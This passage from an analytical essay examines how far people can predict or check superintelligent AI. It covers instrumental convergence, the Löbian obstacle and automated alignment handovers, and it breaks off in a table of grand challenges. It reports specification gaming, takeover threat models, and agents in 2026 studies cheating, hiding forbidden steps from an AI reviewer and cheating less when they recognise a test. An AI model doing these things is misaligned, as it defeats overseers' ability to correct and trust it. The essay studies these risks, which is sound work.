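A system much less capable than people can still surprise them if it searches among options they never considered. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an AI agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick. It stood the red brick on end instead.

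The size of the gap is also hard to know in advance. The blogger apriiori (2025), in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, quotes a story where a character says that a rating gap sums up many small differences in skill, weighted by how often different positions come up. So the rating gap may be a poor guide to how players will do in an unusual position. There are no ratings for running an economy or negotiating a treaty, and nobody has competed against a superintelligence at either.

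People make confident forecasts about contests that have never taken place. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts, with enough confidence to bet life savings on it, that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, would win 100 games before the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. An 800-point rating gap wouldn't justify the bet, because it gives AlphaZero odds of 100 to 1 in each decisive game and so only a 37 percent chance of 100 wins before its first loss. A 95 percent chance would require a gap of about 1,300 points. The bet may still be a good one, because chess programs have played enough games for people to estimate such gaps.

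More intelligence also helps much less in some activities than in others. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence on how quickly uncertainty grows in long-range forecasts. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* works through the example of a ball bouncing off round bumpers, where every small error in aim grows with each bounce. If each bounce multiplied the error by ten, measuring a thousand times more precisely would let a forecaster, whether a person or a superintelligence, predict only three more bounces.

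However, this limits planning more than control. A pinball player with flippers doesn't have to predict the ball's whole path, because they can correct it along the way, as the driver does on the way to the airport. So a superintelligence might still be able to steer the economy even if it couldn't forecast it five years ahead.

### Three grounds for predicting what it wants

If people knew a superintelligence's goal, they could predict a good deal about the results, but they couldn't do so from its intelligence alone. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the "orthogonality thesis" that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom still offers three grounds for prediction: the system's design, what it inherits from people, and the means that would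 help with almost any goal.

If designers give a system a stable goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent system will pursue it more resourcefully. But designers may fail to give it the goal they intended. They can reward the wrong thing, as they did with the tomatoes. A system can also learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. In one case that Thorstad cites, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

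Knowing a system's goal isn't enough to predict its side effects. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. An observer who knew the goal might have correctly predicted a cure without foreseeing the tumours. Only the result matters in chess, but in the world people also care a great deal about side effects, which depend on moves they can't foresee.

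Thorstad thinks such stories underestimate modern systems, which understand instructions much better than agents trained on simple games. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fairly good evidence that language models don't take instructions so literally that disaster follows, but weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do, because the model only had to answer a question. A system that did plan to harm people would have good reason to give the same answer, as Thorstad's discussion of hidden goals implies.

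Bostrom's example of inherited motives is a detailed digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the person's motives even after being made much more intelligent. He warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt those motives. Today's leading systems aren't copies of brains, but they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so people might expect them to inherit some human values in a looser sense.

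AI systems have certainly inherited a lot of knowledge about human values. They may not have inherited the values themselves, because an agent can understand what people care about and still want something else. Bostrom notes how easily people attribute human motives to machines, for example when they complain that a car didn't want to start. The inheritance may also weaken as developers train successors on more AI-generated material. Even people don't keep all their values. Someone who becomes a parent, for example, may come to care about things they didn't care about before.

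Bostrom's remaining ground for prediction applies even when nobody knows a system's final goal. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal, and he lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off and it gets more computers. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence" and expects it to predict behavior better as agents get smarter, because smarter agents are more likely to notice what would help them.

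An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it might make them, count them, and then acquire more resources to check the count again, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued. Bostrom allows for many exceptions, though. An agent with access to reliable advice may not need more intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives late may find that rivals already hold all the resources. Bostrom also stresses that convergence helps to predict an agent's aims, but not the specific actions it will take to achieve them.

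### Does useful mean likely?

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that power would help most agents achieve their goals with the claim that most agents would therefore pursue it. The argument for catastrophe also requires the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money helps with most of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

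Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. But he refrains from robbing the bank because his other values outweigh the money. Whether a superintelligence would have such values depends on its design and what it inherits, so an observer who knew nothing about either couldn't count on it having them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to work out mathematically how much people can predict from convergence. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the option with the highest average value after weighting each outcome by its probability. He also assumes that observers have no idea which outcomes the agent prefers. An agent then has more power if it can choose from a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

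Under these assumptions, some items on Bostrom's list follow easily. Survival leaves an agent with at least as many options as death, since a dead agent has no choices and a living one could usually get the same result by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option either, since the agent can ignore it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's ends, it is useful by definition and the claim is uninteresting. Tarsney avoids this objection by defining power without reference to the agent's own ends, though he accepts that his simplest results are elementary.

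He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent must choose between two kinds of control. A "veto" lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

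| Agent's preferences | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost, so ranking the two kinds of control by power cannot predict both choices. Most real decisions involve trade-offs like this, and convergence may predict nothing about them.

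The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility has no better option, whatever its goals, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting what a system will do when it has a real chance of taking over, which is the situation people fear most.

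However, even a perfectly calculating agent that wants power might leave people in charge if it already has most of what it wants, because an attempt to take over could fail. Suppose the agent values near-absolute power at 1 and a failed attempt to gain it at 0. If it values its present position at 0.9, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90 percent, but if it values that position at 0.2, any chance above 20 percent is enough.

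All this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney calls that a substantive assumption, and Thorstad doubts that it is obviously true of future AI. A system that follows habits or rules, or that pursues different aims on different occasions, might be safer or more dangerous than this model implies, but it would be harder to predict using the model.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

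Some predictions hold whatever a system's goals and however capable it is, because every system faces limits, several of which Genewein and colleagues list. No signal travels faster than light, so nobody on Earth can get a reply from Mars in less than about six minutes. Erasing a piece of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a given space can hold only so much information. Building things takes time and materials. A system that couldn't accurately simulate how a drug affects patients after five years would have to wait five years to find out.

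Other limits come from mathematics. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. This applies to a superintelligence predicting its successors as much as to people predicting a superintelligence. It doesn't stop anyone from proving useful things about a particular program.

Complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require, shows that some problems quickly become impractical to solve as they grow. But its results mostly concern the worst case or the perfect answer. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van with thousands of stops may take far too long, but finding a very good one is much easier. Some supposed limits are also only conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems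 must take. A plan whose safety depends on an unproved limit could fail if an AI disproved it.

The most ambitious attempt to describe the upper limit of intelligence is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. It starts with every hypothesis about the world that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. As observations come in, it revises the weights, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the long run. AIXI gets the best possible Legg–Hutter score, which has the form:

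score = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × V

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes an environment, and V is the agent's expected reward there. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

No agent can beat AIXI on this average, although specialised agents can beat it in particular environments. But even AIXI has to learn from evidence, and it sometimes has to try things to find out what they do. So however intelligent a system is, it can't know facts about which it has no evidence, and people could in principle limit what it learns by limiting what it observes.

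AIXI is much less helpful for understanding systems that people might build. No computer can run it, and practical approximations are still very limited. Its score averages over all computable worlds, while planners care about this one. It also takes the reward as given, so it doesn't show what goals a superintelligence would have. AIXI is an extreme case of Vinge's problem because people know the exact equation it uses to choose but can't compute its choices.

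These limits are of limited use to planners because they are so far beyond human abilities. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near what physics allows. Genewein and colleagues admit that the limits don't easily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate. Planners can use them to rule out feats that would break the laws of physics and to estimate the least time a physical project could take, but they are poor evidence that any other feat is beyond a superintelligence.

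### Checking an answer is easier than finding it

People can sometimes check a smarter system's answer instead of predicting it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether a computer can also solve all of them quickly is the question of P versus NP, and most experts expect the answer to be no.

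Mathematical proofs have the same asymmetry. In a language such as Lean, the writer breaks a proof into steps small enough for a program to check against fixed logical rules. The check doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof, and it is the same whether the author is a student or a machine far cleverer than any mathematician. In 2026 AI produced a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues also cite a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in Lean, which human referees would need a very long time to read.

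Even with a checker, somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people intended, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The AI agents that used a bug to swap a hard conjecture for a trivial one exploited this kind of mismatch. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than finding the proof, or even following it.

Only some claims about software are easy to check. Genewein and colleagues report that AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let a user gain privileges they shouldn't have. Anyone can check such a flaw, even one reported by a superintelligence, by running the attack and seeing whether it works. But no single test can show that a large program has no flaws left, so people would have to place a good deal of trust in a superintelligence that declared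 a system secure.

Most policy questions are even harder. Suppose a government asks a superintelligence whether to let a company train the next model. The consequences might take years to appear, and nobody could rerun those years with the opposite decision. People would also disagree about which consequences were good. If the system had a stake in the answer, it might give the most persuasive argument instead of the most accurate one, and officials would have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to detect this.

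Breaking a question into parts helps somewhat. Officials could check the arithmetic in a cost estimate, look for contradictions in a draft treaty, or test whether a sensor detects what its designers intended. They could also run a clinical trial, although that is slow and expensive. But they could not use these checks to decide how to weigh a cure for cancer against a small chance of losing control, and verifying many details could make them too confident about the part nobody had checked.

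### Which questions people can answer

Whether people can predict what happens after superintelligence depends on the question. The table sorts some questions a planner might ask, but it leaves out when superintelligence will arrive.

| Question about a superintelligence | How far people can answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could it send a message faster than light? | Answerable: no | Known physics forbids it |
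| Would it beat people at chess? | Answerable: yes, if it tried | The rules are fixed, and existing programs already do |
| Is its proof of a given theorem valid? | Answerable, once the proof is in a formal language | A simple program can check every step |
| Would it resist shutdown? | Partly answerable | Survival helps with most goals, but the system might value obedience more |
| Would it try to take over? | Partly answerable | This depends on its goals, its chances and how much it already has |
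| Would it do what its designers meant? | Partly answerable | Tests cover only the situations that people can reproduce |
| Could it cure ageing? | Partly answerable | No known law forbids it, but that doesn't show that anyone can do it |
| Which plan would it choose in an open-ended situation? | Closed | People would have to find the plan themselves |
| What would it discover? | Closed | To describe a discovery in full is to make it |

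People can sometimes plan for a smarter system without predicting what it will do. A bank, for example, can decide to keep less cash on the premises without knowing how a burglar will try to get in. Plans that depend on answerable questions, such as what equipment or evidence a system can access, are more robust than plans that require guessing its strategy.

People can also make some predictions easier by restricting the system. If a superintelligence could output only formal proofs, its users would have much less to predict and could check most of what they received, but they would lose most of its value. Vinge made this objection in 1993, arguing that rules strict enough to make a system safe would also make it clearly less capable than unrestricted ones, and that competition would favour the more dangerous systems.

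## Whether each generation can be trusted to build the next

Many plans for making superintelligence safe rely on each generation of AI to help people check the next. People would start by checking the first very capable system, which would be only a little smarter than they are. That system would help them check a slightly smarter one, and so on up to superintelligence. By the time people had to judge a system far more capable than themselves, they would have help from one that was nearly as capable.

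In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute set out a version of this plan in order to criticise it. They number the systems Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. At each stage, human researchers and copies of Agent N look for ways to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is "scheming", or pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is low enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, including on assessing Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research each time.

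AI models may already play a part in building their successors. According to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI release for which earlier models supervised the training.

### What each handover needs

Agent 0 must not be scheming, because it supplies the evidence about Agent 1, and every later assessment depends on that first one. The gap between generations must be small enough for Agent N to work out how to align its successor, and the estimate of the risk must be accurate. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to check that research. Even a system with entirely good intentions could produce work that is too hard for people to follow.

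Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways the plan could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research. The researchers could fail to find a way to align the next system, but they would know they had failed and could stop. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices, so that the company deploys a misaligned system it believes is safe. The paper is mostly about this third failure, which can happen without bad intent from anyone.

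Errors are easy to miss in alignment research because so much of it depends on judgement. A company can't test whether a system would cause a catastrophe by giving it a real chance to. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then decide what the results imply about a stronger model in real use. Experts disagree about such questions, and their shared opinion can be wrong for a long time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Experiments and a new theory eventually persuaded them otherwise, and the decades of error did little harm because nothing terrible depended on the question.

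These errors could be harder to catch when AI systems make them than when people do. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a scheming test, where the model under test might see it. Agents can produce far more research than people have time to read, and some of their arguments might eventually use concepts that no human understands.

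### The odds over ten handovers

Even a small chance of failure adds up over many generations. If each handover has a 99 percent chance of preserving the intended goals, the chance that ten in a row do so is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. At 95 percent per handover, it is about 60 percent. For a 99 percent chance that all ten succeed, each handover would have to work about 99.9 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the real probability, and no existing test could distinguish 99 percent from 99.9 percent.

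This calculation treats the handovers as separate risks, but one flawed system can shape all its successors. The 0.99 is the chance that a sound system produces a sound successor. A flawed system might have almost no chance of producing one, especially if it designs its successors to share its goals. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of later ones.

But people might catch a flaw and repair it before the next handover. The table shows the chance that the tenth successor has the intended goals if people have some fixed chance of correcting each flawed system in the next generation.

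| Chance that a sound system's successor is sound | Flaws never repaired | One in five repaired at each handover | Half repaired at each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

With a 50 percent chance of repair at each step, a process that works 95 percent of the time does about as well as one that works 99 percent of the time and never repairs anything. Work on detecting and reversing mistakes could therefore be as valuable as work on preventing them. The table assumes, though, that a flawed system does nothing irreversible while it is in charge.

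Flaws could also become less likely to be fixed as systems improve. A flawed system would be helping to look for them, and a scheming one would try to hide them. Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in AI research may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. Anthropic says it is unsure how this would turn out. It thinks aligned models might discover solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they found none. But it also thinks today's rare misbehaviour could compound over generations, becoming more common and less well understood until people lost control.

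The chance of failure may also rise with each handover, because more capable systems produce work that is harder to check. If it starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every generation, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is 88 percent after seven handovers but 28 percent after ten. A company would probably have a long record of success just before the most dangerous handovers.

### When the evidence shares a flaw

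The handovers may also share a cause of failure, such as a testing method that every generation inherits. This can make the overall odds better or worse than multiplying the odds for each handover would imply. If there is a 5 percent chance that the method is worthless and it otherwise works perfectly, the chance that all ten handovers succeed is 95 percent, not 60 percent. But the fact that the first nine systems passed is no evidence that the method works, because they would also have passed if it were worthless.

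The same problem arises within a single handover. Suppose a company runs ten tests on a new system, and each would miss a schemer half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would miss any schemer. The chance of a schemer passing all ten rises roughly fiftyfold, to about one in twenty, even though each test alone would still miss a schemer only about half the time.

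Bowkis and colleagues think research by AI agents is especially prone to shared errors. Copies of one model have the same training and so probably the same blind spots, while human researchers have at least had different teachers. Many of the shared assumptions will be unknown, and some may fail suddenly when a new system gains a new ability. More papers by the same agents would then make the company more confident without making it much safer.

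### Trust by proof

Mathematical proof might avoid these problems, since a valid proof leaves no probability of error to multiply. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, spent several years studying whether one system could prove its successor safe. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named the general problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). A system has to approve a smarter successor without foreseeing its choices, so it must reason about the successor in general terms, much as a passenger can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing the route.

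In the terminology of LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it can build successors that reason as it does, and they can do the same, and so on indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a serious obstacle to tiling in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose system A acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. A is trying to build B, a faster system that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

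1. A can't foresee B's actions, so it has to approve B's rule in advance.
2. A knows that B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that B is safe, A also needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
4. A accepts only what it can prove from T, so it has to prove this about T by using T.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, applies to any consistent or inconsistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such a set can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself.
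6. A needs step 3 for every action B might take. T would then have to prove that every one of those actions is safe, including the dangerous ones.

A set of axioms that proves everything safe is useless, so A can't approve B, even though B reasons exactly as A does. A could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger set can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation would then lose reasoning power, which defeats the purpose of building more capable successors.

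The obstacle applies to blanket approval. If B sends A a proof that a particular action is safe, A can check the proof and accept it, just as people can check a smarter system's mathematics. But A would have to check every action, and B would lose much of its speed advantage.

Later work solved parts of the problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves found constructions that let a line of systems continue without getting weaker, but these relied on contrived axioms or gave limited guarantees. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the same institute described "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They proved that a reasoner using it comes to trust its own future probabilities. This works well for beliefs, but a successor also has to act, and LessWrong's list of further work includes a post on why tiling is hard even for these reasoners.

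The research continues on a small scale. One reader of Abram Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* asks whether the obstacle needs solving if designers keep the top level of a system fixed and let only the levels below it improve. That would make the problem easier but would also rule out improvements to the top level.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't block current practice, because no AI company approves its models by proving them safe. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, and they still rely on it. But the obstacle does rule out a system approving an endless line of successors by simple proof, with no doubt accumulating from one to the next. Companies have to rely on tests and research, which leave some uncertainty.

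### AI systems as alignment researchers

In 2026 researchers began to measure how well AI can do this research. The first large result came in April, from a safety project at Anthropic. It addressed the central problem of succession, which is how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. It measured how much a training method closed the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student would reach if trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60 and 80, a student that reaches 75 with only the teacher's help has recovered 75 percent of the gap.

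Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments, shared results on a forum, and could submit any number of answers for scoring.

The comparison favours the agents, which had far more working hours and could build on the people's work. The result is still impressive on a problem that people had found difficult, but results elsewhere were weaker. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics but only 47 percent on coding, and the second-best made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's full training system, the gain was half a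 point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they set it up badly, and they tried only one idea. But a method has to work on full-scale models to be useful in a real handover.

The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student give that answer. The researchers understood the problem well, so they were able to catch such entries and disqualify them.

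A broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved every one. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers withheld another benchmark entirely.

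The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the leading method for each also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the results didn't generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, so the success depended on people having already found several good ways to measure each failure.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The costs are easier to compare, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

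One part of the study came close to a real handover. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 examples. The trained model's alignment scores approached those of the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the succession strategy, but the scores covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to reduce, and a successor's most dangerous flaw might be one that nobody had thought to measure.

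Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. That reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that the agents would overlook, and the true rate could be higher.

### AI systems as judges

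In both studies, people chose the goal and a computer scored the results. Approving a successor requires judgement about research that no computer can score, and AI is much worse at such judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the ratings differed widely and the raters felt confident.

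Even on these clear cases, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice only 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance, and most models did worse. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, the test can't reliably rank the models.

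The test has weaknesses. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* estimates that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and notes that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. And the experts might sometimes be wrong, so a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with them. But a company that deferred to the model for that reason would need some way to show that the model was right and the experts wrong.

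Evidence from other fields is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention an analysis in which AI now judges experiments better than a human expert baseline. Models may therefore be good at predicting which experiments will work but poor at choosing important ones.

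Honest reporting is a more basic requirement. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a research integrity check, mostly because they described work that the systems hadn't done. The exact number is doubtful because GPT-6 Astra, which did the checking, was also one of the systems tested and ranked first. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality about two-thirds of the time. Even if many of the verdicts were wrong, people couldn't safely approve a successor based on such papers without checking the work behind them.

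### Whether a test predicts real conduct

The succession strategy also requires a successor to behave in use as it does in tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in a setting designed to tempt it to cheat. When the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the setting was part of a test of behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

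peralice did this work in a couple of days, with one setting, and calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a company that relied on an obvious test would underestimate the cheating about fivefold. It would also get the comparison between generations partly wrong. The newer model did cheat less, but the obvious test would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

OpenAI's models raise similar doubts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first public model to reach its "High" threshold for helping AI improve itself. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. So the systems best able to build successors are becoming harder to assess. The year's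 incidents of agents acting outside their instructions make it difficult to be confident that current models would be a sound Agent 0, though they don't prove that any system was scheming.

### Handing over or waiting

Anthropic's reason for automating alignment research is that safety will fall behind if AI speeds up the work of making systems more capable while people do the safety work by hand. Wen and colleagues add that their field has more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so agents that took over the well-defined problems would free researchers for the vaguer ones. Anthropic also suggests that testing many ideas might make up for poor judgement, because agents have the capacity to try ones that an experienced researcher would dismiss.

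Having AI agents generate many ideas is a good substitute for judgement when a reliable test can pick out the ones that work. Without such a test, people only have more ideas to review, and Anthropic accepts that the bottleneck would then move from producing ideas to evaluating them. It hopes that agents will find better ways for weak supervisors to train strong models, and that developers could use those methods to train agents to make the harder judgements.

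Bowkis and colleagues explain why this hope is hard to verify. Developers could train agents on tasks with known answers and trust the skill to carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, but they can't confirm that it does. They could instead break a hard judgement into easier parts, perhaps by having two AI systems debate it in front of a human judge. But some parts would still require judgement, and no current method properly combines answers that share assumptions.

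Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, argues in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) that alignment techniques should improve before AI builds large parts of itself. He writes that today's failures are more or less tolerable because companies can observe them and respond, but that handing over this work without better techniques would mean "rolling very scary dice". His argument is sound in that a flaw is easiest to fix before other systems inherit it. But waiting helps only if people use the time to get better at the judgements that AI can't yet make, and only if less careful developers wait too.

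The evidence so far supports handing part of safety research to AI agents. They are already good at searching for ways to reduce a failure that people can measure, and refusing their help would slow the research for little benefit. They have not shown that they can choose what to measure, weigh a body of evidence or decide whether a successor is safe. People aren't especially reliable at these tasks either, as the 77 percent agreement suggests, but their mistakes are less likely to match those of the system under review.

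Some experiments could show when to hand more of the work to AI. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could repeat this with each new generation of AI and record the share of errors missed. Planted errors may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the test would probably underestimate the share of real errors that people miss. But if the share missed rose from one generation to the next, a company would have evidence for stopping before the next handover.

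## Which decisions can wait for smarter systems

If people end up with trustworthy AI systems far more capable than themselves, much of today's planning could look like wasted effort. Those systems could probably draft a better treaty in an afternoon than diplomats could in years. If the systems are untrustworthy and take over, nobody will get to carry out the plans. On this view, people should work on alignment now and leave everything else for later.

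MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) raise this objection in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in order to answer it. They agree that deferral is often right. For instance, AI may soon do the work of someone who searches for new drugs by hand today, and do it far faster. But they argue that some decisions will have to be made before AI can help with them, and that some opportunities will be gone by then.

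### A century of progress in a decade

Their argument starts from how much might happen at once. They imagine everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving within ten years. The atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to choose his response. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

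People and institutions wouldn't speed up along with the technology. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, it would make 150 days' worth of progress in that time.

To estimate whether this could happen, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the standard growth equation to technology as a whole. They set λ (how much extra labour helps) at 0.75 and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) at 2.4, so progress needs an ever-growing supply of researchers. The calculation for a century of progress in a decade goes as follows:

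1. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To hold that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of the usual 4 percent. Over ten years that is 1.4^10, or about 29-fold.
3. Multiplying the two gives a rise of roughly 620-fold.

On MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative assumptions, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches the human total, or about ten-million-fold altogether. That leaves a large margin for error, but research also needs laboratories and time for experiments. They allow another factor of ten for this and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. In a footnote, they try a harsher model in which extra researchers soon have little to do but wait for results. The ten-million-fold rise then produces productivity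 growth of about 20 percent a year, while that pace of progress requires about 15 percent. They concede that the case is no longer clear on this model, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

A century of technological progress in a decade is therefore plausible but far from certain. But the argument about deferral depends on whether a decision arrives before AI can help with it, which could happen even if progress only doubled in speed.

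### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenge" for a development that could make the future noticeably better or worse, depending on how people handle it. The table lists eight of them and the main reason each might not be able to wait for smarter systems.

| Grand challenge | Example | Why it might not wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems disempower people | It could come before trustworthy help |
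| Destructive technology | Engineered pathogens, or swarms of insect-sized armed drones | It could come before trustworthy help |
| Concentrated power | A ruler commands an army of completely loyal robots | Both reasons apply |
| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can get expert-level arguments for any falsehood | It could come before trustworthy help |
| Locked-in values | A regime makes its ideology permanent | Chances to prevent it could disappear |
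| Digital minds | Companies create AI systems that may be able to suffer | Chances to set good rules could disappear |
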